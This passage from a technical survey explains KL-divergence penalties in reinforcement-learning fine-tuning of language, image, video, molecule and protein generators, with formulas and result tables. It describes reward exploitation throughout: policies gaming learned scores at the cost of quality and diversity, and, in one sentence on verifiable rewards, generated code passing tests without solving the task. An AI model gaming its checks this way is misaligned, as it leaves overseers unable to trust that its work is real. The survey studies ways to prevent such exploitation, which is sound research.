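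Diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling in or denoising a whole passage, make the problem worse. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) estimates one log-ratio for the entire reply, so the exponential in k3 can become very large. If a reply's log-probability is 20 nats higher under the reference model than under the policy, k2 is 200 and k3 is about 485 million. The paper uses k2 because it trained stably in a comparison of all three estimates on Sudoku puzzles.

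### Charging a token for what follows it

Even with the correct gradient at each token, a penalty in the loss omits an early token's effect on how far later tokens diverge from the reference model. If a model begins a proof in an unusual way, its next hundred tokens may diverge by 3 nats in total. The gradient for the whole reply also attributes those 3 nats to the opening token, while a token-by-token penalty counts only that token's own log-ratio.

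*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* restores this effect without disturbing the group's rewards. It first computes GRPO's advantage, then subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end of the reply. The paper compared this with ordinary GRPO, with and without a penalty in the loss. Averaged over its six mathematics tests, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts was:

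| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty in the loss | Penalty including later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.2% | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.5% | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 55.6% | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

The ordinary penalty in the loss raised all six scores for the 4-billion-parameter model and lowered all six for the largest model. Including later tokens helped greatly at 30 billion parameters but was slightly worse than the ordinary penalty at 4 billion. Because the effects varied so much between models, one model's result isn't enough to decide whether the penalty helps reasoning in general.

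Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, reach the opposite conclusion about later tokens. They argue that a penalty on whole replies doesn't help when the reasoning is long and the rewards are reliable, and that developers should penalise each token separately. Noise may be the reason, since the sum of the log-ratios of thousands of later tokens varies widely. In their tests of question answering with a search engine, WARP, an earlier method with a whole-reply penalty, averaged 10.6% accuracy, against 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. WARP may differ from GRPO in other ways too, so the gap is weak evidence about the penalty alone. Shah and colleagues, who had good results with a whole-reply penalty, limited replies to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments.

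### Why many recipes drop it

DAPO, an open-source training recipe from 2025, removed the KL penalty from GRPO, and many researchers copied it. Dr. GRPO, another GRPO variant, and Magistral, a reasoning model from Mistral, also removed the penalty.

One reason to drop the penalty is that a verifiable reward leaves no reward model to exploit. Unlike a learned score, a program that compares the final answer with the correct one remains just as reliable when the reasoning looks strange. Checks can also have loopholes, such as tests that generated code can pass without solving the task, but a developer can fix these directly. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, trains models to use tools for mathematics, with a rule-based check and no KL term.

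Developers also omit the penalty because they want the model to change a great deal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *AgentMath* (2025) both omit it to encourage exploration. A long solution with false starts and corrections is improbable under a reference model that answers in a few lines. If a 5,000-token solution diverges by only 0.05 nats per token, the total is 250 nats. With DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, the penalty would be 10 points, while a correct answer might earn only 1. With a β of 0.001, the penalty would be 0.25.

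Leaving out the penalty also saves memory and computation. The reference model is a full copy of the network and has to process every sampled reply. With 30 billion parameters at two bytes each, it takes about 60 gigabytes. GRPO had already removed PPO's reward-predicting network, so without the reference model, the policy is the only large network left to store.

Recipes without the penalty usually keep PPO's clipping, which limits each update but not the total change. *AgentMath* also raises the upper clipping limit, as DAPO does, so that rare but useful tokens can become common more quickly. Scores on mathematics tests don't measure whether models trained without the penalty forget more.

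These reasons make it plausible that training on mathematics doesn't need a penalty, but the experimental results are mixed. Dropping the penalty helped the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but hurt the 4-billion-parameter one. Zhang and Ba found that a small positive β was necessary to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights rather than a small added set.

The penalty can also stabilise asynchronous training, in which some machines keep generating replies while others update the policy. This saves time, but the replies come from versions of the policy that are several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, with replies up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with a β of only 0.005, using either k1 in the reward or k3 in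 the loss. They saw the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. The reward reliably checked the answers, so the penalty was compensating for old samples, much as it did in Jaques and colleagues' early work on chatbots, where the policy learned from a fixed batch.

### Reference models that move

Developers can also keep the penalty and update the reference model as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version of GRPO that trains in rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy becomes the new reference model, and the reward model continues training on new samples mixed with 10% of the old data. DeepSeek's later reasoning model, R1, was trained with a small β and a refreshed reference model. ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, also reset its reference model during training. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*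 (2025) updates the reference model repeatedly and reports stable training. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

A reset makes the penalty drop suddenly to zero. Zhang and Ba move the reference model gradually instead, using an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights:

new reference weights = η × old reference weights + (1 − η) × policy weights

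With η = 0.99, a weight that is 0.30 in the reference model and 0.50 in the policy becomes 0.302 in the new reference model. The recommended setting applies this update every 10 training steps. At that rate, if the policy stopped changing, the reference model would take about 700 steps to move halfway to it. The method needs no more memory than an ordinary penalty, because the moving reference model replaces the fixed one.

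They tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 43.0% before reinforcement learning, 50.3% after GRPO and 52.8% with their method. The model was also more likely to get at least one correct answer in 16 attempts with their method than with GRPO.

On the search tasks, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the moving reference raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. A more precise estimate of the KL divergence then brought a larger gain, to 42.3%. This estimate computes the divergence exactly for the 32 most probable tokens at each position and samples one of the remaining tokens to estimate their contribution.

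The 42.3% was for forward KL. Reverse KL alone averaged 36.4%, but adding a term that encourages variety raised the average to 42.5%, the highest in the comparison. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* had found reverse KL better for mathematics, so the better direction seems to depend on the task and on how much variety the policy needs.

A reference model that is updated to follow the policy limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually move. Rawlik and colleagues' repeated updates of the prior work the same way. If moving references work at least as well as fixed ones, the penalty probably helps reasoning training mainly by keeping it stable. This may not hold in other settings, since Kang and colleagues' image generator broke down when they replaced its reference model every 32 steps.

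### Practice by 2026

Developers have not settled on whether to keep the KL penalty. For training on human preferences, Lambert reports that most implementations still used a KL penalty to a reference model as of 2026. Among recent methods for verifiable rewards, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* has no penalty, while *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is built entirely on one. It trains the policy so that β log(π/π_ref) for each reply matches the reply's advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average penalised reward of other replies to the same question. With β = 0.1, a reply with an advantage of 0.5 should have a log-ratio of 5 nats, which makes it about 150 times as probable as under the reference model. β cannot be zero in this method, because β and the reference model define the training target.

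*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes training reasoning, tool use and general assistance together, with rule-based rewards for the first two and a learned reward model for general requests. Its developers adjust the strength of the penalty by domain, and found that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. This would make sense if the penalty mainly compensates for unreliable rewards, although the developers don't give that explanation. Zhang and Ba cite DeepSeek and Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as evidence that large training runs still commonly use a KL penalty.

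The companies with the strongest closed models generally don't publish their training objectives or values of β, so outsiders can't tell whether they use a KL penalty when training those models to reason.

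## Continuous-time and flow-matching models for images and video, 2024–2026

DPOK's penalty compares two Gaussian distributions at every denoising step, so it needs a sampler that adds noise at each step. Most newer image and video generators use flow matching, which adds no noise during sampling, so the starting noise alone determines the output. Researchers had to change the sampler before they could compute a KL penalty for these models.

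### A path from noise to image

To train a flow-matching model, developers draw a straight line between a training image x_0 and random noise x_1:

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1

The velocity along this line is x_1 − x_0. A pixel with the value 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise has the value 0.2 at the midpoint and a velocity of −1.2. The network receives x_t, t and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity by minimising the squared error of its prediction. Many lines pass through the same x_t, so the best prediction is the average of their velocities. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and takes small steps against the predicted velocity until t = 0.

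This sampler can reach only one next point from each x_t. The KL divergence of a step is therefore zero if the policy and the reference model move to the same point and infinite otherwise, and neither value is useful for training. *JKO-GRPO* (2026) describes the problem as the lack of a transition density. Since the starting noise is random, the finished images do have a distribution, but calculating their density takes a lot of computation because it requires tracking how the flow stretches or squeezes the space around each path.

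Adding noise to the sampler solves this, provided that a correction keeps the distribution of images the same. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, used such a correction, as did Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*. A step of length h becomes

x_new = x − h v + (σ² h / 2) s + σ √h ε

where v is the predicted velocity, ε is fresh Gaussian noise and s is the score, the direction in which the probability density rises fastest. The noise spreads the images out and the score term pulls them back. Suppose that one pixel's values follow a normal distribution with variance 1, so that s = −x, and that a step adds noise with variance 0.02. The correction multiplies every value by 0.99, which lowers the variance to 0.98, and the noise brings it back to 1.00.

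Developers don't have to train another network to find the score, because it follows from the velocity:

s = −( x + (1 − t) v ) / t

The same network can therefore drive a deterministic sampler or a noisy one, and with the noisy one each step is a Gaussian again.

### The divergence between two noisy paths

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, treated generation as a continuous process. They wrote the fine-tuned model as the original plus an extra push, u, at every moment. In a short interval dt, the push moves the mean by u dt, while the noise has variance σ² dt. By the formula for two Gaussians, the interval adds ‖u‖² dt / 2σ² to the divergence, and the whole path adds up to

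KL(paths) = E[ ∫ ‖u‖² / 2σ² dt ]

if both models start from the same distribution of noise. With u = 0.2 and σ = 0.5 throughout a path of length 1, the divergence is 0.04/0.5 = 0.08 nats, whether the sampler takes ten steps or a thousand. This is the squared control force that Kappen and colleagues had found in 2009.

### Why fixed starting noise biases the result

Fine-tuning with this penalty doesn't generally produce the tilted distribution, because it can change how samples develop from the starting noise but not the distribution of the noise itself. Each starting point therefore gets its own tilted distribution, and the policy can't move probability from starting points that lead to low rewards to ones that lead to high rewards.

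Suppose there are only two starting points, A and B, each used half the time. The reference model makes a good image 80% of the time from A and 20% of the time from B. Good images get a reward of 1, all others get 0, and β is 1.

| | Good images from A | Good images from B | Good images overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Best policy with fixed starts | 92% | 40% | 66% |
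| Best policy that also chooses its starts | 92% | 40% | 73% |

In the tilted distribution, e/(e + 1) = 73% of images are good. To reach that share, the policy has to start from A 64% of the time. The bias is largest with a deterministic sampler. If A always led to a good image and B always to a bad one, fine-tuning in this way would have no effect, as Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out.

Uehara and colleagues dealt with the bias by training a second diffusion model to produce the starting points. They first generated samples from the original model and trained a network to predict the reward from the starting noise. They then trained the second model to favour starting points with high predicted reward, with its own KL penalty. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model from those starting points by backpropagating the reward's gradient through the sampling steps. *Fine-tuning of diffusion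 models via stochastic control* (2024) treated this approach rigorously and extended it to other divergences.

Their clearest test used DNA sequences eight letters long, because they knew how strongly each sequence really binds to a human protein. They trained the generators on a learned reward and then checked the true one:

| | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty, fixed starts | 1.00 | 0.76 |
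| No KL penalty, gradient traced through a random number of steps | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| KL penalty and learned starts | 0.989 | 0.88 |

Without the penalty, the model produced the same sequence every time. The random cut-off, borrowed from AlignProp, did almost nothing to prevent overoptimisation. The method in the last row differs from PPO in both its optimiser and its starts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the learned starts. Uehara and colleagues also report faster training than PPO on images, and a lower divergence than without the penalty, but they had no true reward to check there.

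### Enough noise to forget the start

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found a simpler remedy that needs no second model. If the sampler adds enough noise early on, the finished image no longer depends on where it started. In the example, A and B would each lead to a good image half the time, the best policy would raise both to 73%, and there would be nothing to gain from choosing between them. They call such a sampler memoryless. For the straight-line paths above, the noise level they prescribe is

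σ = √2 × √( t / (1 − t) )

The memoryless noise level is infinite at the noise end and falls to zero at the image end. Fine-tuning provably must use this level if developers want to choose any noise level afterwards, including none, and still sample from the tilted distribution. In a one-dimensional example, fine-tuning with a constant noise level led to the wrong distribution. The original sampler for diffusion models is memoryless, but the samplers in common use are not.

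Their training method, Adjoint Matching, requires a reward with a gradient. It generates an image with the memoryless sampler, computes how the reward would change with each pixel, and carries that gradient g back through the steps of the original model. At every step, it then trains the new velocity towards

v_ref − (σ²/2) g

The target is the original velocity plus a correction, so it already includes the penalty and no separate term is needed. The reward is multiplied by λ, which equals 1/β.

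They fine-tuned a flow-matching model on ImageReward, with three runs of 40,000 prompts each. The strongest competitor was DRaFT-1, Clark and colleagues' method of tracing the reward through only the last step. These results are for images generated without noise:

| | Match to prompt (ClipScore) | Predicted human preference (HPSv2) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
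| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.001 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.00008 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

At about the same predicted preference, Adjoint Matching kept two thirds of the original diversity and DRaFT-1 kept about half. The penalty reduced the loss of diversity but did not prevent it, which fits GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that the optimum is itself narrow when β is small. The two methods also optimise the reward differently, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

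### Flow-GRPO

Adjoint Matching can't use a reward that has no gradient, such as a count of the objects in a picture. For such rewards, Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO uses GRPO, which generates several outputs for each prompt and compares their rewards. A deterministic sampler can vary these outputs only through the starting noise, so Flow-GRPO needs the noisy sampler for exploration as well as for the penalty.

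Its penalty has the same form as DPOK's. In terms of the velocities, the KL divergence of a step is

(h/2) ( σ(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ )² ‖v − v_ref‖²

This penalty is the exact KL divergence between two Gaussians, so developers don't have to choose between the estimators k1, k2 and k3. But like other penalties in the loss, it leaves out how an early step affects the divergence of later steps.

Liu and colleagues set σ to a√(t/(1 − t)), with a = 0.7. Substituting this into the formula gives

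(h/2) ( a/2 + 1/a )² × ( (1 − t)/t ) × ‖v − v_ref‖²

The factor (1 − t)/t is 1/9 at t = 0.9, early in sampling when the image is mostly noise, and 9 at t = 0.1, when the image is nearly finished. The penalty for the same change in velocity is therefore 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. Early steps mostly determine an image's layout and late steps its detail, so this penalty probably leaves the policy fairly free to rearrange objects but limits changes to texture and sharpness.

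Flow-GRPO's noise schedule has the same shape as the memoryless schedule, but with a multiplier of 0.7 instead of 1.41. Flow-GRPO uses noise during training and generates the final images without it. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that only the larger multiplier guarantees that the model still samples from the tilted distribution when the noise is turned off, so Flow-GRPO's optimum may be somewhat biased.

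Flow-GRPO used only 10 denoising steps per image during training, instead of the 40 used afterwards, which made training over four times as fast. The training images had visible flaws, but GRPO only needs to rank them.

### Quality and diversity with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model with 2.5 billion parameters, on three tasks. The first was GenEval, a test of composition with prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes". The reward was based on an object detector's output, and an image with three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75. The second task was writing a given phrase on a sign, with a reward based on the number of wrong letters. The third was matching human preference, as scored by PickScore. They set β to 0.04 for the first two tasks and 0.01 for the third.

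They then measured image quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts. DeQA scores freedom from blur and distortion, and higher is better on every measure:

| Trained on | KL penalty | Score on that task | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Composition | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| Composition | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
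| Text on signs | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text on signs | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| Human preference | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| Human preference | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

Before training, the model scored 0.63 on composition, 0.59 on text and 21.72 on PickScore. The KL penalty hardly affected the gains on any of the three tasks, and it prevented most of the damage to image quality on composition and text.

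This is much better evidence for the penalty than InstructGPT provided, because DrawBench differs from the training templates. A penalty measured on training prompts about giraffes and signs preserved the quality of other pictures, probably because every image needs sharp edges and natural texture. A policy that loses them diverges more from the reference model on any prompt. By contrast, a chat model can forget French without changing its English replies, so a penalty measured on those replies would not rise. The experiment didn't test a similarly separate image ability, such as drawing in a style that none of the training prompts called for.

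Without the KL penalty, quality scores on the preference task held up, probably because the scorers resemble PickScore. But the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures, whereas images trained with the penalty stayed varied. The evidence for this is sets of sample images rather than a measure of diversity, and the collapse did not show in any of the scores in the table.

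Liu and colleagues also conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early. Training with the penalty took longer but reached the same reward without losing quality, whereas a run without it would have had to stop at a lower reward to preserve quality. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without improving the gold score. The findings may differ because a proxy score can rise without any real improvement, while a higher GenEval score mostly means that the right objects are in the picture.

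Some abilities carried over to new prompts. The composition score rose from 0.64 to 0.90 on kinds of objects left out of the training set. Training on two to four objects raised accuracy at drawing five or six from 13% to 48%. The researchers don't report these figures for training without the penalty, and they acknowledge that the policy still occasionally exploited the reward.

### DanceGRPO and video

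In the same month, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) published *DanceGRPO*, which applied GRPO to both diffusion and flow-matching models for images and video. They left out the KL penalty because they had seen "minimal performance differences" without it. The two groups could both be right, because in Flow-GRPO's experiments the penalty made almost no difference to the score being trained and its benefits appeared only on other measures.

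DanceGRPO's own results include a loss of this kind. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX, a flow-matching image model, on HPS-v2.1, a model of human preferences, the pictures looked unnaturally oily and the model got worse at composition. Adding CLIP's text-matching score as a second reward fixed both problems:

| | HPS-v2.1 | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
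| Trained on HPS-v2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| Trained on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

The second reward restored composition by measuring something close to it, but it also reduced the gain in HPS-v2.1. A developer has to know what the model is losing to choose such a reward, but not to use a KL penalty. Stable Diffusion 1.4 didn't lose composition when trained with HPS-v2.1 alone, and its GenEval score rose from 0.421 to 0.521.

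Xue and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo, an open text-to-video model, on two scores from the reward model VideoAlign. The visual quality score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and the motion score from 1.37 to 3.85. Because the model was trained on these scores, the increases could reflect overoptimisation, but artists also preferred the trained model's videos in a comparison on 200 prompts. For SkyReels-I2V, which animates a still image, they trained only on the motion score, since the image already fixes most of what appears. That score rose by 91%.

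Video training became unstable and the model exploited the reward when samples for the same prompt started from different noise. Xue and colleagues therefore started all samples for a prompt from the same noise. This removes differences in reward that come only from the starting noise, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the original model.

Later work has brought the penalty back in weaker or more selective forms. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 on several rewards at once. Compared with training without the penalty, the policy trained with a β of 0.001 exploited the easier rewards less early on and finished with a higher score on GenEval2, a composition test, and no individual reward ended up lower. *GARDO* (2025) concentrates the penalty on images whose rewards are uncertain. GARDO also updates the reference model gradually and gives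 extra reward for diversity, according to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026).

### Training without step probabilities

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, avoided the noisy sampler altogether. They generate images with any sampler, give each a score r between 0 and 1, and add noise to the finished images as in pretraining. For each noisy image, the ordinary training target is the velocity v. With the method's strength setting at 1, the loss is

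r ‖v_new − v‖² + (1 − r) ‖(2 v_old − v_new) − v‖²

where v_old comes from the model that generated the images. Suppose v_old is 1.0 and the target is 1.4. A perfect image, with r = 1, pulls the new velocity to 1.4. A worthless one, with r = 0, pushes it to 0.6, the same distance in the opposite direction. At r = 0.5 the two effects cancel and it stays at 1.0. The part that learns from bad images is essential, because without it the rewards collapsed almost at once.

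This objective contains no step probabilities and no KL penalty. The weights of the model that generates the images are a moving average of the trained model's weights. When they were replaced completely after every round, training progressed quickly at first and then collapsed. Updating them very slowly was stable but took too long.

DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 on GenEval in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Zheng and colleagues also trained one model on five rewards together, and it scored 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text rendering. Two scores it wasn't trained on also rose, ImageReward from −0.58 to 1.49 and the aesthetic score from 5.13 to 6.01. Part of this gain only replaces the effect of guidance, a standard technique for making images follow the prompt more closely, which the researchers didn't use. With guidance, the original model scored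 0.85 on ImageReward and 5.36 on aesthetics. Training on many rewards may have made each one harder to exploit. However, these scorers have similar aims, and Flow-GRPO's preference run had shown that such scores can stay high while variety disappears.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) found that models trained with DiffusionNFT tended to produce plain white backgrounds, a fault that the scores did not reflect. Adding a KL penalty whose strength adapts during training made these backgrounds less common and kept the rewards high. A method that doesn't need a KL penalty to compute its updates may therefore still benefit from one as a restraint.

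*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to models that predict the average velocity over an interval. *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (2026) trains a model that alternates between generating text and images. Its text objective includes the usual KL penalty to a frozen reference, while its image objective is a reward-weighted loss like DiffusionNFT's, which does not require probabilities.

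### Selecting images instead of penalising steps

Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, showed that developers can control the divergence between the fine-tuned and reference models' finished images without computing it. Developers generate images from the reference model, keep those with the highest rewards, and fine-tune on them. The distribution of the kept images is the exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective, but one that uses a reshaped version of the reward.

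If a method keeps the better of every two images, an image that is better than 90% of the reference model's output becomes 1.8 times as common, and one that is better than only 10% becomes a fifth as common. By the best-of-N formula, the kept images diverge from the reference by log 2 − 1/2 = 0.19 nats. This divergence is between finished images, so it avoids both the looseness of the path bound and the bias from fixed starting noise. However, it applies to the kept images used for training, and a network that fits them badly could end up further from the reference.

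They also developed a version that fine-tunes only the early steps. It selects partly denoised images by the reward of the finished image and trains the model to generate them. The original model then completes the image. A very noisy image is a weaker predictor of the final reward, but its distribution is simpler to learn, so the best stopping point is at an intermediate noise level. Leaving the last steps to the original model also constrains the policy, since fine-tuning can't change how those steps render detail.

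On Stable Diffusion 2, this version improved VQAScore, a measure of how well an image matches its prompt, by 8.81% over the original model and outperformed policy-gradient methods. Anil and colleagues argue that leaving out the KL term makes large-scale training unstable and that penalising whole paths gives poor results. Flow-GRPO's results show that penalising whole paths does not always give poor results.

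### Image generators that use tokens

Some image generators work like language models and generate a picture as a sequence of tokens, each representing a small part. They give an exact probability for every token, so developers can compute the usual log-ratio without a noisy sampler or a bound. The survey *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) lists three systems that apply GRPO to such models. SimpleAR combines GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, while T2I-R1 and ReasonGen-R1 also train the model to reason in words about the picture.

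The KL divergence can be large for image tokens even when the image barely changes, a problem that words mostly don't have. Two tokens may stand for almost the same shade of blue, but the divergence treats them as unrelated. If the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 and the policy swaps these, the divergence at that position is 2.5 nats, although nobody could see the difference. *Learning What to Trust* (2025) describes STAGE, a method for related problems. Ordinary GRPO gave contradictory gradients and unstable entropy because image tokens represent continuous qualities, and STAGE was designed to reduce both.

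### Real images in place of a reference model

The largest experiment in this area replaced the reference model with data. DDRL, as *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* reports, penalises the forward KL from real images to the policy:

KL(p_data || π)

Minimising this is at least roughly equivalent to ordinary training on real images, so DDRL is the image version of InstructGPT's pretraining mix. Its developers tested it using more than a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations. The survey concludes that such data is critical for preventing reward exploitation in large-scale training.

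According to the survey, DDRL also prevents the model from forgetting kinds of images found in the data. Forward KL should help with this, but DDRL changes both the direction of the divergence and what the policy is compared with. InstructGPT's experiment also changed both, so neither can show whether the data or the direction does more to preserve the model's earlier abilities.

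## Speech, music, molecules and robots, 2017–2026

A KL penalty needs a reference model worth staying close to and a way to compute how far the policy has moved from it. Many generators outside text and images have both. Some represent molecules, music or robot movements as tokens, so the usual log-ratio works unchanged. Others use diffusion and need a bound on the KL or a different formula for it. Depending on the field, the reference model may have learned which strings describe real molecules, which proteins fold into a given shape, or how to push a block across a table.

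### Molecules

Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in a notation called SMILES. Most random strings are meaningless, because every ring that opens must close and each atom can form only a few bonds. Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent network on 1.5 million molecules from ChEMBL, a database of compounds tested for biological activity, until 94% of its strings were valid. Their fine-tuning method, REINVENT, starts from a copy of this network. Each string gets a score S between −1 and 1, and a target for its log-probability, the augmented likelihood:

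log P_target = log π_ref + σS

Training minimises the squared difference between this target and the policy's log-probability. The target is the log of the tilted distribution with β = 1/σ, but without the term −log Z, so the target probabilities need not add up to one. When the software differentiates the loss on fresh samples, the missing constant drops out on average, and the gradient is proportional to that of the penalised objective. REINVENT therefore applies a reverse KL penalty, although its formula contains no KL term.

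In one test, Olivecrona and colleagues rewarded similarity to celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, after removing the drug and its close relatives from the reference model's training data. Celecoxib had a log-probability of −19.2 under this reference model and a score of 1. A version without one methyl group was more probable, at −15.2, but scored only 0.74. With σ = 15, the formula gives them almost equal targets of −19.2 + 15 = −4.2 and −15.2 + 11.1 = −4.1. After training, each molecule made up about a third of the policy's output.

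The obvious ability to protect is writing valid strings, since an invalid string does not represent a molecule. Developers can also include validity in the reward, because a program can check it. Olivecrona and colleagues did this when they trained policies to avoid sulphur. They gave a valid molecule without sulphur a score of 1, an invalid string 0 and a molecule with sulphur −1.

| | Reference model | Reward only | Reward plus log π_ref | REINVENT |
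|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 94% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Molecules without sulphur | 66% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| Average molecular weight | 371 | 585 | 232 | 367 |
| Average number of rotatable bonds | 5.4 | 30.0 | 2.8 | 5.4 |

With the reward alone, the policy wrote long chains of carbon, which are valid and free of sulphur but look nothing like drugs. Adding log π_ref to the reward produced small, simple molecules instead. As in *Sequence Tutor*'s plain Q-learning, this is only half of the KL penalty, so the best policy always writes the one string with the highest total. Short strings are favoured because they tend to have high probabilities under the reference model. Only REINVENT kept the other properties of the reference model's molecules. Since the reward already protected validity, the reference model contributed chemical realism, which the reward did not include.

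The reference model also influences what a policy can find. In a test targeting a dopamine receptor, REINVENT raised the share of molecules predicted to be active from 2% to 96%, even when the reference model had not been trained on any known active compounds. It then rediscovered 7% of held-out known actives, compared with 13% when the reference model had been trained on such compounds.

In *REINFORCE-ING Chemical Language Models for Drug Discovery*, Thomas, Bou and colleagues (2025) compared a likelihood term with a full KL penalty on 23 design tasks. Adding the reference model's log-likelihood to the reward raised chemical validity by up to 12% but cut diversity by up to 20%. Adding the KL penalty to the loss raised validity by up to 18% and exploration by up to 12%. Both slightly reduced the policies' scores. The KL penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next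 token, in the forward direction, so it penalises a policy for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model. The likelihood term depends only on the probability of the whole string, so it rewards the strings most typical of the reference model.

Short training may need neither. In the same benchmark, which allowed 10,000 molecules per task, 64% of REINVENT's molecules passed a set of chemical filters, compared with 62% from plain policy-gradient training with no reference model. The policies in the sulphur test trained on about 128,000 molecules, which gave them much more time to drift. REINVENT's approach remains in use. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) builds on REINVENT4, an open-source version that still trains towards the augmented likelihood.

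### DNA and proteins

Diffusion models can also generate sequences of letters. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in at random times. In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (2024), Wang, Uehara and colleagues derived a KL penalty for such models and used it in a method called DRAKES.

The model gives each possible change, such as turning a particular blank into a G, a rate Q. In a short interval dt, the change happens with probability Q dt. If the reference model's rate is Q_ref, the change adds

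( Q log(Q/Q_ref) + Q_ref − Q ) dt

to the divergence. The logarithm covers the case in which the change happens, and Q_ref − Q covers the case in which it doesn't. If the reference rate is 1 and the policy's is 2, the penalty grows by 2 ln 2 − 1 = 0.39 nats per unit of time. Summing over all possible changes and over the whole generation gives the divergence between paths. Every sequence starts from the same blanks, so the bias from fixed starting noise that affects image models doesn't arise, and the optimum is exactly the tilted distribution.

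DRAKES backpropagates the reward's gradient through the generation steps, as DRaFT does for images. A choice between letters has no gradient, so during training DRAKES replaces each chosen letter with a mixture of letters weighted almost entirely toward the chosen one.

Wang and colleagues first designed enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes, for a line of human liver cells. They trained two reward models on different parts of the data, one for fine-tuning and one for testing. They also used an independent classifier that predicted whether the cell's machinery could reach the DNA, as it should in an active enhancer.

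| | Pretrained model | Without KL penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted activity (test reward model) | 0.17 | 6.44 | 5.61 |
| Accessible according to the classifier | 1.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Correlation with the most active natural enhancers (three-letter patterns) | −0.06 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Approximate log-likelihood under the pretrained model | −261 | −281 | −264 |

The test reward model gave higher scores to the unpenalised sequences. Wang and colleagues attribute this to similar regions in the two parts of the data, which would lead the two reward models to make the same mistakes. A held-out reward model is therefore a weak check on overoptimisation if its data resembles the training data. The penalty steered the policy towards high-scoring sequences that also occur in nature, even though the pretrained model's own output did not resemble highly active enhancers.

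The protein experiment is a better test of preservation. The pretrained model receives the three-dimensional shape of a protein's backbone and writes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it. The reward was predicted stability, which says nothing directly about whether the protein has the right shape. On shapes that were not used in fine-tuning, the results were:

| | Pretrained model | Without KL penalty | With KL penalty |
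|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to be stable | 36.6% | 100% | 86.4% |
| Predicted to fold into the right shape | 90.9% | 34.1% | 91.8% |
| Both | 34.4% | 34.1% | 78.6% |

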